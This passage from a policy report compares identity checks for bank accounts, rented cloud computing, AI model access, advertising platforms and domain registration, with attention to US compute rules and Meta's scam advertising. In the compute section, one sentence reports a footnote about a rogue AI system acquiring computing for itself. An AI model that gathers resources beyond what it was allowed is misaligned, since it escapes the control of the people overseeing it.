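Reminding firms of the rules had little effect on its own. Mentioning the FATF's standard barely changed the share of firms that offered a company without identity documents. In the US sample, mentioning enforcement by the Internal Revenue Service cut that share from 11.1 to 7.6 percent, but mainly because more firms stopped replying. However, *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) found that firms in tax havens did respond to references to international law, perhaps because they had more reason to expect consequences.

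According to Findley, Nielson and Sharman, banks were indifferent to a richer customer because large organisations handle applications with standard procedures that leave little room for judgement. This explanation fits the evidence. Incentives could still matter, even though the banks' indifference seems to count against them. The employee who answers an email may gain nothing from a $30 million customer, but the executives who set the compliance budget have a lot to gain from keeping it small.

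In October 2024, TD Bank's US business pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit money laundering and to violating the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law, and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. According to the Justice Department, executives had held the compliance budget flat while the bank grew, and the bank left about 92 percent of its transaction volume unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. The bank knew about these gaps and didn't fix them. One launderer moved more than $470 million through the bank and gave employees gift cards. Better document checks at sign-up would have done little to prevent this, since the launderer used accounts in other people's names.

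The Financial Conduct Authority fined the British app-based bank Monzo £21.1 million in July 2025 for weak controls during a period of rapid growth. At sign-up, Monzo had accepted customers who gave well-known London landmarks as their home addresses. The regulator ordered Monzo in 2020 to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers, but the bank then took on more than 34,000 of them.

In both cases the law already imposed the duty, and the penalty came years after the conduct began. A fine of that size gives other banks a reason to spend more on their checks, but it comes too late to stop a particular attacker from using an account. The combined evidence suggests that written duties work best when they name a step an inspector can verify, such as keeping a copy of the owner's passport, and when someone inspects. A duty to judge each customer's risk is much harder to inspect, and the experiments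 found little sign that firms were carrying it out.

### Cost and exclusion

Defenders of banks usually reply that stricter checks are expensive, stop little crime and shut out honest people. *Debanked* (2024), a paper from the IEA, a free-market British think tank, argues that account closures punish many tens of thousands of innocent people a year and that there is no evidence that the duties added since 2017 have reduced crime. It proposes that the government, not the banks, should pay for the checks. That might make banks more willing to take customers who are expensive to investigate, but it would not help customers whom banks refuse because they fear a fine.

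Critics of the banks share some of these doubts. The FATF's executive secretary said in 2019 that the preventive measures expected of banks had "a 100% failure rate" and too often became a box-ticking exercise. But the lack of evidence that the rules reduce crime doesn't show that they have no effect, because it is hard to count the launderers who never tried to open an account.

The evidence of exclusion is firmer where banks deal with one another. A bank in a small country often needs a correspondent account, which is an account at a larger foreign bank, to make international payments. Large banks have closed thousands of these accounts, particularly in smaller economies, according to *International Institutions and Spillover Effects*, which argues that the closures have also hurt trade. *Blame Game*, a study of the politics behind the closures, observes that complaints about over-regulation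 became influential only once banks began closing accounts. Earlier criticisms that the rules were unfair or ineffective had achieved less.

The bank experiment helps to explain how a control can exclude honest customers and still provide weak security. A bank that refuses companies because of where they are registered avoids the cost of investigating them, but it also turns away honest owners, such as an exporter in Dhaka who cannot easily move her business. Someone who wants a shell company to hide behind can register it in a country the bank accepts.

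## Cloud computing and access to AI models

Most companies that rent out computing power decide for themselves what to ask customers, so a person whom every bank has turned away may still be able to rent a computer. Egan and Heim pointed out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that US cloud providers had no duty to verify a customer's identity, even before giving access to the most advanced AI chips. The US government has since proposed a rule that would have required identity checks, and adopted a different one that mainly concerns where a customer's parent company is headquartered.

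### What the customer has to show

To rent a small server, the shopkeeper enters an email address, a phone number and her card details, and the server may be running within minutes. The provider asks the card issuer to approve the charge. If the issuer approves it, the provider learns that the card works and can cover the charge, and sometimes that the billing address matches. The issuer does not share the passport it once examined, and the person entering the details may not be the cardholder. If the card is stolen, the provider may not find out until the owner disputes the charge, perhaps weeks after the server was used.

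A provider can avoid relying on the issuer by doing its own check, such as examining a document, comparing a face or looking up a company. These checks cost money and put off some customers, which is probably why few providers do them for a server that rents for a few dollars a month.

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips with fast connections between them, and these chips are scarce enough that buyers usually have to request them in advance. Orders worth tens of millions of dollars generally go through a sales team, and Egan and Heim suggest that providers may already run something like know-your-customer (KYC) checks on these buyers to make sure they get paid. But a company with good credit can pass that kind of check without revealing who owns it.

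People can use a restricted AI model without renting hardware by sending requests to the developer's computers, where the model runs. The developer may ask them for an identity document and a selfie before letting them use the riskier functions.

### A proposal for the largest users

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government make computing providers identify their largest customers, using rules adapted from banking. The requirement would apply above a threshold measured in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. A project's total is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they could calculate this total without looking at a customer's data or code.

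Egan and Heim suggested starting with a threshold equal to the computing used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models of 2023. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so only a handful of projects would have reached it. The provider would receive a warning when a customer reached, say, 50 and then 80 percent of the threshold, and would cut off anyone who reached it without completing the identity check. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use far less computing than this or far more.

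For customers above the threshold, the provider's duties might include:

- collecting the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors
- identifying key staff and all beneficial owners, with their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers, and checking these against government registers
- asking in outline what the computing is for, and who else will use it if the customer sublets
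- watching for changes in use, and keeping records of access granted or refused
- reporting high-risk customers to the government, such as companies on sanctions lists, companies with unexplained funding, and anyone requesting far more computing than the leading models need

An unusually large request is a useful warning because, unlike most of the other items, it works even if the customer gave a false name.

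Egan and Heim acknowledge that providers would struggle to verify what customers say they are using the computing for. Some providers sell "confidential" computing, which is designed to keep the provider from seeing the customer's data. A customer could also split a project among several accounts or providers, much as bank customers have split cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. To catch this, providers would have to compare customer lists, which US competition law might restrict. Egan and Heim suggest government guidance on what providers may share, and cryptographic methods that reveal only the customers two firms have in common.

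They also hoped that the federal register of company owners, due to open in January 2024, would make shell companies less useful. That register no longer covers US companies, so this part of the proposal is weaker than it was in 2023.

The threshold would need regular revision, because better algorithms achieve the same results with less computing. It would miss smaller specialised models, some of which already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons. The proposal also does not address the computing needed to run a finished model. A footnote recommends making sure that anyone who obtains computing is a legitimate legal entity, so that a rogue AI system could not acquire more computing for itself. The scheme's detailed checks would apply to such a system only if it tried to use about as much computing as a leading developer.

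### A proposal for every foreign customer

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (January 2024) covered all foreign customers of US providers, however little they rented, including those on free trials. It was meant mainly to counter foreign hackers and to ensure that the police had records they could request, but a separate section dealt with reporting the training of large AI models.

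The provider would first determine whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, a category that includes anyone located in the United States. If they were, the remaining duties would not apply. A foreign customer would have to give a name, an address, the locations where it would use the service, its means and source of payment, an email address and a phone number. The provider would also record the IP addresses from which the customer used or managed the account.

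The draft set the same standard of proof as the bank rule, a "reasonable belief" about the customer's true identity, and let each provider choose which documents or databases to rely on. It was stricter on timing because it called for verification before the account opened. But it also required providers to set terms for customers who used an account while verification continued, so the difference might have been smaller in practice. Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after an account was closed or last used, and ensure that foreign resellers of their services ran similar programmes.

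Exempting US persons could encourage foreign customers to claim to be American. The draft partly addressed this by requiring "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who made that claim. A provider that took this requirement seriously would have had to check its American customers at least once too, so the exemption would have spared it only the later paperwork.

The proposal had not become law by March 2025, when AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, collected its text. It relied on two executive orders, President Trump's January 2021 order on malicious cyber activity and the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI, which Trump had already revoked. The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final version since.

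### The export rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still rent them in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had advised that providing computing capacity was not itself subject to its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

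Export licensing had already started to include customer checks. Conditions for chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, require the buyer to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The new rule applies customer checks much more widely. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). The Commerce Department told CBS News, in *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, that the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

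Under the rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Because the parent's headquarters count, a Chinese group cannot avoid the rule by renting computing power through a subsidiary in Singapore.

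Total processing performance (TPP) is a measure of a chip's speed. It is the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At that speed, 758 H100s exceed the threshold of 12 million (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the same figure, equal to 95 servers with eight chips each. Only 334 of Nvidia's newer, faster B200s, or 223 of its B300s, exceed the threshold.

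This threshold limits how much computing a customer can use at one time, whereas Egan and Heim's would limit the total over a whole project. At 400 trillion operations per second each, about 40 percent of their rated speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, 758 H100s would need about two years to perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a common estimate for training GPT-4. A Chinese company could rent slightly fewer chips indefinitely without triggering the export threshold. If it rented 5,000 chips for a weekend, it would exceed that threshold but remain far below Egan and Heim's.

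A seller must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them, and be able to show BIS what it learned. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

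The rule can also apply because of whom a data centre's customers serve. For example, it can apply when a German firm signs the contract but trains AI models for a Chinese company or supplies it with models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect that data centres may have to rewrite contracts to learn about their customers' customers. Katten advise data centres to ban resale to restricted companies and to add up each customer group's computing across linked sites, because the threshold applies to those sites as a whole.

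The duty also continues after delivery. If a data centre later starts serving restricted companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs permission, even if the chips never move (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). When a sale needs no licence, the seller must warn the buyer about this rule (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

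Data centres that already served these companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. An application still pending on that date will not be enough. The provision applies to data centres supplying a "significant volume" of computing. The rule does not define this term, but WilmerHale think BIS probably has the 12 million threshold in mind. It is also unclear whether a data centre must add together the computing it provides to separate restricted customers.

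BIS also said that a 2023 rule already required a licence when a company from a restricted country used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Nvidia has started requiring its partners to sell 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese clients, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

Parts of the rule may lack a legal basis. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it explicit power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but more than ten months later the Senate had not acted on it. The law firm WilmerHale read BIS's support as a sign that the agency thought it needed new powers.

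### Who falls under each rule

The export rule depends on where a company and its parent are headquartered. Someone who rents a single server under a false name is hundreds of chips below the threshold. Even a customer renting 800 chips under a false name is covered only if the name conceals a link to a restricted country. The rule also does not cover chips installed in the United States, because nobody has exported them. The table compares the rule with the two earlier proposals.

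| Customer | Egan and Heim's proposal | January 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreigner with a false name renting one small server from a US provider | Not covered | Provider must verify identity | Not covered |
| Chinese-owned company renting 1,000 H100s in Texas from a US provider | Check if total use nears the threshold | Provider must verify company and owners | Not covered |
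| The same company renting 1,000 H100s from a Malaysian operator | Not covered unless Malaysia adopts the scheme | Covered only if the operator resells a US service | Licence needed |
| French company renting 20,000 H100s in France from a US provider | Check if total use nears the threshold | Provider must verify company and owners | No licence, unless it works for a restricted company |

Only the 2024 proposal would have required a provider to identify the person renting the small server, and it is not in force. The export rule could help a little indirectly, because a data centre that has to screen its customers' owners may find it simpler to question every customer. But those questions would mostly concern ownership, and the experiments with company-formation firms and banks give little reason to expect good answers from a customer who wants to hide it.

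The rule is more effective for large clusters than those experiments suggest. A data centre that loses its supply of advanced chips cannot easily replace it, just as the sellers of counterfeit software struggled to replace their banks. Small servers, however, are easy to find, including from hosts that do not check their customers' identities.

### Identity checks by AI developers

Some AI developers have introduced identity checks without being legally required to. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves before using some of its more advanced models through its API, which lets customers build the models into their own software. Someone at the organisation submits a government identity document from a supported country, and OpenAI said that one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. The limit makes it harder to open many accounts, because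 a forger would need a new document for each organisation or have to wait three months to reuse one.

In February 2026, OpenAI added a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets individuals who verify their identity, and companies that apply on behalf of their staff, use its models for security work with fewer refusals. Finding a software flaw involves much the same work whether someone means to repair it or exploit it, so the wording of a request often does not show their intent. A verified name at least gives OpenAI someone to hold responsible for misuse.

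In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began asking some users for a physical government-issued photo ID and, in some cases, a live selfie. It asks when a user wants to use certain capabilities or as part of its safety and integrity checks, so many customers may never be asked.

An AI developer can make better use of an identity check than a server company can, because the developer handles both the request and the answer. It can notice that a customer who claimed to be protecting a hospital's network is attacking someone else's, and a verified identity makes it harder for that customer to return after a ban. However, organisation verification identifies one person, while anyone with the organisation's access key can send requests, including someone who has stolen it. Models that anyone can download and run on a rented server do not require an account with the developer. Neither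 company appears to have published a false accept rate for its checks, so it is hard to say how many impostors they stop.

### Privacy, cost and customers who go elsewhere

The 2024 proposal would have required the most personal information. Providers of all sizes would have held the home addresses, payment details and connection records of every foreign customer, most of whom would have done nothing wrong. The draft required encryption or similar protection, but stolen records would be useful to the impostors the checks were meant to stop. Egan and Heim's scheme would collect similar details about far fewer people, mostly the owners and managers of large companies. The export rule raises a more commercial concern, because a data centre may have to identify its customers' clients.

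Egan and Heim quote an estimate that US financial firms spent $40.7 billion preventing financial crime in 2022. They argue that their scheme would be much cheaper because it would involve only a few large providers and customers. This seems right for large training runs. A $10,000 check would add 0.02 percent to the cost of a $50 million project. But a $2 check on a customer renting a $5-a-month server would take 40 percent of the first month's revenue. Providers also need a reason to do the checks properly. Egan and Heim note that from 1972 until 1985, when the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000, US banks largely ignored their duty to report large cash transactions.

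Egan and Heim warn that if the United States acted alone, it could also drive customers who value privacy to countries with looser rules and, over time, weaken its own position in computing. The 2024 proposal was the most exposed to this risk, because small servers are for sale almost everywhere. The export rule partly avoids it by applying to American chips abroad, so it covers a data centre that serves restricted companies above the threshold whether the centre is in France or Malaysia. However, Katten explain that the rule separately requires a licence to send the chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. An operator without a US parent therefore has a reason to build in France instead. The rule also gives Chinese companies another reason to use Chinese chips, and it may lead data centres to refuse customers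 with any link to a restricted country, much as some banks do.

The benefits are mostly predictions so far, because the export rule is too new to have a record and nobody has tried Egan and Heim's scheme. Their best argument for controlling rentals instead of banning them is that a provider can switch off a rented chip at any time, whereas a government cannot recall an exported one. The provider can do this even if its identity check was imperfect, but it first has to learn that something is wrong. That is more likely with a customer renting thousands of chips than with one renting a server for $5 a month.

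## Advertising platforms and domain registration

Like an AI developer, an advertising platform can see much of what its customers do with their accounts, because customers submit the advertisement and the web address it links to. The platform can therefore reject an obviously fraudulent advertisement without knowing who submitted it. A verified name helps mainly when the fraud is less obvious or when a banned customer returns.

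### Who has to prove an identity

To advertise on Facebook or Instagram, both owned by Meta, the shopkeeper first needs a user account. She can create one with an email address or phone number, plus a name and birthdate that Meta may never check. A Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2025), found that advertisers Meta had banned could sign up again.

Meta (2026) says it decides which advertisers to check more thoroughly based on factors such as where the advertisements will appear, whether the advertiser has broken the rules before, and whether fraudsters often abuse that type of advertisement. Since 2018 it has also required political advertisers in the United States to provide an identity document and confirm a US address.

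Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify every advertiser, and in 2025 it said it had verified more than 90 percent of them. It asks for a legal name and address, along with an identity document or company registration papers, and shows the advertiser's name and location to the public. *Kto zapłaci za scam?*, a legal commentary by Kościelska, reports that since September 2021 Google has also required financial advertisers in Britain to show that the Financial Conduct Authority has authorised them. This requirement can exclude unlicensed sellers of worthless investments who would pass an identity check because they use their own names.

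Google's 90 percent is a share of advertisers, whereas Meta usually reports a share of revenue. Verified advertisers brought in 55 percent of Meta's advertising revenue in 2024 and about 70 percent by late 2025. In November 2026, a Meta policy director said the company had verified 50 percent of its advertisers, according to *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor*, a Turkish news report. A few large retailers can account for much of a platform's revenue, so the verified share of revenue can be high while many small advertisers remain unverified. Meta's analysts found in 2022 that 70 percent of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Meta says it routinely disables such accounts, some of them on the day they open.

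### Payment accounts and rented accounts

Advertising platforms, like server companies, have often treated a working payment account as partial evidence of identity. In February 2018, US prosecutors indicted the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran political influence campaigns. They alleged that people working for the Agency used the Social Security numbers and birthdates of real Americans to open PayPal accounts, and then used such accounts to buy advertisements on social media. If the allegation is right, any advertising platform that took those accounts as evidence of identity repeated PayPal's mistake.

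Agencies create a different problem, because the platform may know the agency without knowing its client. Articles reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* describe how this worked in China, where Meta earned over $18 billion in 2024 from companies advertising to people abroad. Meta sold most of these advertisements through 11 large agencies. The large agencies recruited smaller ones, which dealt with the advertisers and could run advertisements through the large agencies' accounts. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study the market, concluded that buying access to an account was "trivially easy".

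The large agencies' accounts also had some protection from enforcement. When Meta's software flagged one of their advertisements, the advertisement stayed up until an employee reviewed it, which could take days. This made a rented account more useful to a fraudster than a new one in their own name. A hijacked account has a similar advantage, because its rightful owner may already have passed verification.

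A Reuters reporter tested the system by creating advertisements that promised a return of 10 percent a week. He used his real name and told the intermediaries that he wanted to run banned advertisements. They set up accounts for $30 or less each, and more than 20,000 people saw the advertisements. His identity made no difference to the firms renting out the accounts. Because he did not pretend to be someone else, the test did not measure how well Meta detects impostors.

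Verifying the agencies did not solve this. Meta stopped accepting new Chinese agencies in 2023 because of the harm they caused, then began accepting them again in 2024. The agencies it newly verified that year were soon selling $240 million of advertisements a year, half of it from advertisements that broke Meta's safety rules. Meta stopped verifying new agencies again in late 2024.

Company records did not help much either. More than half the advertisements from one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers, a Chinese company, broke the rules against deceptive practices. Reuters looked for the company's listed address and found that it did not exist. Meta said it later cut ties with the company.

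Ordinary enforcement had more effect while it lasted. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned advertisements from 19 percent of Meta's Chinese revenue to 9 percent. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 percent. Meta says that the team was always temporary and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China.

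### What Meta knew and when it acted

Meta projected in late 2024 that 10.1 percent of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. The category includes illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products as well as fraud. A separate estimate put revenue from "higher risk" scam advertisements, which show clear signs of fraud, at about $7 billion a year.

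Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10.1 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it included many legitimate advertisements. He said Meta later arrived at a lower number, which he declined to give, and that the documents presented "a selective view". Meta has published no replacement figure, so the $16 billion is best read as an internal estimate that the company disputes, and the true amount is unknown.

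Meta's treatment of advertisers it already suspected of fraud matters more for identity checks. Its software estimated the probability that an advertiser was committing fraud, and Meta banned the advertiser only if that probability was at least 95 percent. Likely fraudsters below that threshold could keep advertising but had to pay more in Meta's auctions for advertising space. If the estimates were accurate, Meta let advertisers with a score of 90 percent stay even though nine out of ten of them were fraudsters.

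A high threshold protects honest advertisers from a wrongful ban. Stone said the surcharge had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced revenue. But Meta was also lenient when it had more than a statistical suspicion. According to the documents, a small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, and some large advertisers collected more than 500 strikes. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its revenue. Stone said this was a projection, not a hard limit.

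A passport check would have changed little for an advertiser whom Meta suspected and kept.

### The price of checking everyone

Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking those who remained unverified could cost up to 4.8 percent of total revenue, according to Carrier Management. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, 4.8 percent is about $7.9 billion, so the possible loss of revenue was larger than the cost of the checks. That revenue would have come partly from fraudsters and partly from honest businesses that could not or would not complete the process. The documents also suggest that Meta could have introduced the checks in any country within six weeks.

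A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta a price of at least $20 per advertiser. Meta says it turned the company down because its verification process took too long, regardless of price. A one-off $20 fee is small compared with the thousands a business might spend on advertising, but it could exceed the platform's profit from a customer who spends $30 to promote a school concert.

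Reuters also reported that Meta's strategy was to accept universal verification only where the law required it. Stone disputed this. He called verification "not a silver bullet" and said it worked best alongside more effective tools. The Chinese evidence gives his view some support, although Meta's staff wrote in November 2024 that customer checks were widely understood to reduce scams. An internal review in April 2025 concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google, but it gave no reasons, so Google's wider verification is only one possible explanation.

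In March 2026, Meta promised that verified advertisers would bring in 90 percent of its advertising revenue by the end of the year. When The Record asked why the target was not 100 percent, Meta replied that the remainder would come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. Meta's revenue exceeded $200 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from advertising, so the remaining 10 percent would be around $20 billion, more than the disputed $16 billion estimate for scams and banned goods. The exemption is safe only if Meta can tell, without verifying identity, which advertisers are low-risk businesses and which are fraudsters posing as them.

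### Taiwan and Singapore

Taiwan and Singapore required Meta to verify advertisers, while most other countries did not. This is close to a natural experiment, because researchers can compare outcomes before and after the law changed without having designed a trial.

In 2023, Taiwan passed a law requiring identity verification for advertisers of financial products. Regulators were dissatisfied with Meta's response, and in 2024 they extended the requirement to all advertisers on the major platforms. Meta's staff expected a fine of $180,000 for every scam advertisement from an unverified advertiser, and calculated that the fines could exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan. The company complied before the deadline. At $20 a check, one fine would pay for 9,000 verifications, so Meta had a much stronger incentive to comply than banks have when a penalty arrives years later.

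Before the change, about 18 percent of Meta's advertising in Taiwan by value, or $342 million a year, broke at least one rule against false advertising or banned products. Unverified advertisers produced twice as much of this material as those who had submitted their details. Fraudsters have more reason to avoid giving their names, which may explain part of the difference.

The available measures of what happened next are hard to compare. The table includes a figure from Poland and the Chinese enforcement drive, which did not depend on verifying every advertiser.

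| Where, and who counted | What they counted | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan and Singapore, Meta's own tests | Scam advertisements immediately after verification began | Down by up to 29% |
| Taiwan, digital ministry | Investment scam advertisements | Down 96% over about a year |
| Taiwan, digital ministry | Advertisements impersonating someone | Down 94% over about a year |
| China, Meta's internal figures | Banned advertisements as a share of revenue | From 19% to 9%, then back to about 16% |
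| Poland, Meta | Rate at which users reported scam advertisements | Down 83% in two years |

Meta's 29 percent comes closest to isolating the effect of verification, because it measures the immediate change. But Meta gave it as an upper figure ("as much as") and had reasons to doubt the policy. The ministry's numbers cover two types of scam that the government was specifically trying to stop. During the same period, Taiwan built an AI system to scan advertisements on Meta's platform, opened a portal where citizens could report fraud, and partnered with private companies. It also fined Meta about $590,000 in 2025 for four violations. Verification may have made these other measures more effective, but it cannot account for the whole 96 percent.

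How a platform defines a scam can affect the number it counts as much as its verification policy does. Singapore's police once sent Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff decided that only 23 percent, about 34 examples, broke its written rules. The others included offers of 80 percent off designer clothes and advertisements for fake concert tickets. If Meta's tests used the same rules, they would have missed many of the advertisements that the police considered fraudulent, both before and after verification.

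Regulators' own counts can also be misleading. Japanese officials used to search Meta's public library of advertisements to judge how well the company was removing scams. Meta's employees worked out which words people searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. Within months they were finding almost none. Stone said this was a real improvement because the advertisements also disappeared from Facebook and Instagram. Removing those advertisements was an improvement, but the search results would have improved faster than the platform as a whole. Reuters listed several other places where Meta used this approach, and Taiwan was not among them.

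User reports are also an imperfect measure, because people may stop reporting when nothing happens. Meta's *Wzmacniamy w Polsce ochronę przed oszustwami* (2026) gives a figure of 83 percent for Poland. Yet when CERT Polska, Poland's cybersecurity response team, reported 122 fraudulent advertisements between January and November 2024, Meta refused to remove 106 of them, according to Kościelska. Outside estimates may also be flawed. Meta's *Prostujemy* (2026) objects that Instrat, a Polish think tank, assumed that every advertisement Meta had removed was a scam and projected a year's total from three days of data. These objections are serious if Meta describes the method correctly.

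### Where the blocked advertisements went

Many of the blocked advertisements ran in other countries. Meta lets an advertiser choose several countries at once, so when the rules stopped an unverified advertiser from reaching people in Taiwan, the software showed the same advertisement more often in the other countries. A fraudster did not have to open a new account or even notice the change. According to a document from March 2025, the revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and this "would go for harm as well".

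Reuters did not report what share of the advertisements moved to other countries, only that Meta recovered much of the lost revenue. Taiwan's rule therefore had a smaller effect globally than locally, but it probably had some global effect, because some fraudsters specifically wanted Taiwanese victims. An advertisement in Chinese for a Taiwanese celebrity's supposed investment fund is unlikely to do well in Brazil. Fraudsters who only need a large audience, in any country, lose much less from the rule.

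Singapore's government was still dissatisfied at the end of 2025. Its home affairs ministry said scammers used Meta's products more than any other platform, and it planned to extend the verification measures. Meta's staff had concluded that only worldwide enforcement would stop scams from shifting between countries. Scammers could still move to another platform.

### Duties in the European Union

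EU law does not yet require platforms to identify every advertiser. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, makes online marketplaces collect and check information about their traders, but Kościelska points out that this duty does not extend to advertisers. The Act requires platforms to label each advertisement with the name of whoever it promotes and, if different, whoever paid for it. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce serious risks to their users.

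On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* announced that Meta had not done enough about the risk from scam advertisements. A senior EU official said that Meta's measures were "easily circumventable" and did not "adequately establish" who the scam advertisers were, according to Hindustan Times' *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads*. The Commission wants stronger procedures for identifying who is behind an advertisement. Meta rejects the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6 percent of the company's worldwide annual revenue.

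In November 2025, the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed on a more specific rule for financial advertisements. The Payment Services Regulation would require the largest platforms and search engines to check that financial advertisers are authorised, or legally exempt, in the country concerned. This resembles Google's rule in Britain, except that a platform that knew about fraudulent content and left it up could also have to compensate payment firms that had refunded the victims.

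Meta already applies part of this voluntarily in Poland. In August 2026, two days after the Polish government had asked the Commission to fine it at least €250 million, Meta announced that it would verify every financial advertiser targeting people there. But a fraudster can present an advertisement for an investment scheme as a newspaper interview with a celebrity, so the platform first has to recognise that the advertisement is financial.

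### What a domain buyer has to show

Most fraudulent advertisements lead to a website, which needs a domain name. A registrar sells the name, and a registry keeps the master list for each ending, such as .com or .dk. When researchers studied spam domains in 2010, a merchant using spam who lost a domain could buy another within minutes for a few dollars. A strict identity check could slow that replacement if the merchant could not get an equally good name elsewhere.

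ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the domain name system, sets the rules for registrars that sell generic endings such as .com. Its 2013 standard contract requires registrars to check that contact details have a valid format. Within 15 days of registration, the registrar must also confirm the email address or phone number, for example by asking the customer to return a code. If the customer does not respond, the registrar must verify the details manually or suspend the domain.

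A returned code does not confirm the customer's name, and a site set up to steal passwords may have already done so before the 15-day verification period ends. Since April 2024, ICANN has also required registrars to act when they have good evidence that a domain is being used for phishing, malware or similar abuse, regardless of who registered it.

Article 28 of NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, goes somewhat further. Registries and registrars must collect the customer's name, email address and phone number, keep them accurate and complete, and publish their procedures for verifying them. They have 72 hours to answer justified requests for the data from police and others with a legitimate interest. The article does not require an identity document or a face comparison. The directive's preamble suggests verifying at least one means of contact, so a country could implement the article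 with a check close to ICANN's existing one. Member states had until October 2024 to put the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline.

### Denmark's identity checks

Denmark introduced real identity checks for .dk domains in 2017. Customers living in Denmark confirm who they are with the national electronic identity. The registry assesses foreign customers for risk and asks the riskier ones for documents before their domains work. At least for those customers, registering a .dk domain is much more like opening a bank account than buying a .com domain.

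The registry reported that the share of .dk online shops suspected of selling counterfeit or otherwise infringing goods fell by 98 percent, from 6.73 percent in November 2017 to 0.12 percent within about two years. This is the largest reduction anyone has attributed to an identity check on advertisers or domain buyers. But the registry was measuring the results of its own policy without a comparison group, and suspected counterfeit shops are only one kind of abuse. The figure does not cover phishing sites that criminals set up by breaking into an honest owner's website, which an identity check on new customers would not prevent.

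It also doesn't show how many shops moved to another domain ending. The best evidence on that comes from China, where the .cn registry began requiring written applications and identity papers in December 2009. *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (2011), by Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, compared registration records with the domains that appeared in spam. New spam domains under .cn fell sharply, and spammers turned to .ru, the Russian ending. The rule clearly kept them out of .cn, but it did much less to reduce spam overall.

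Having to move from .dk to another domain ending may hurt a counterfeit shop more than a spammer, because Danish shoppers probably trust a .dk address more than an unfamiliar one. A person who needs a website only to receive clicks from an advertisement has little reason to care about the ending. Article 28 could affect some of these people because it also covers registrars that sell .com domains in the EU, but a buyer can still choose a registrar that does no business there.

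## Hiring and freelance platforms, and the North Korean worker scheme

If the shopkeeper needs a programmer, she can hire one online without meeting him. She then has to check his identity, and if he passes, he may get a laptop and access to her systems as well as wages. North Korea, which sanctions have cut off from the US financial system, has sent thousands of IT workers abroad to get remote jobs under other people's names. US prosecutors have traced some of them through employers, tax records, banks and payment firms. These cases are the fullest documented test of whether one false identity can pass checks in several sectors.

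### What each hiring check compares

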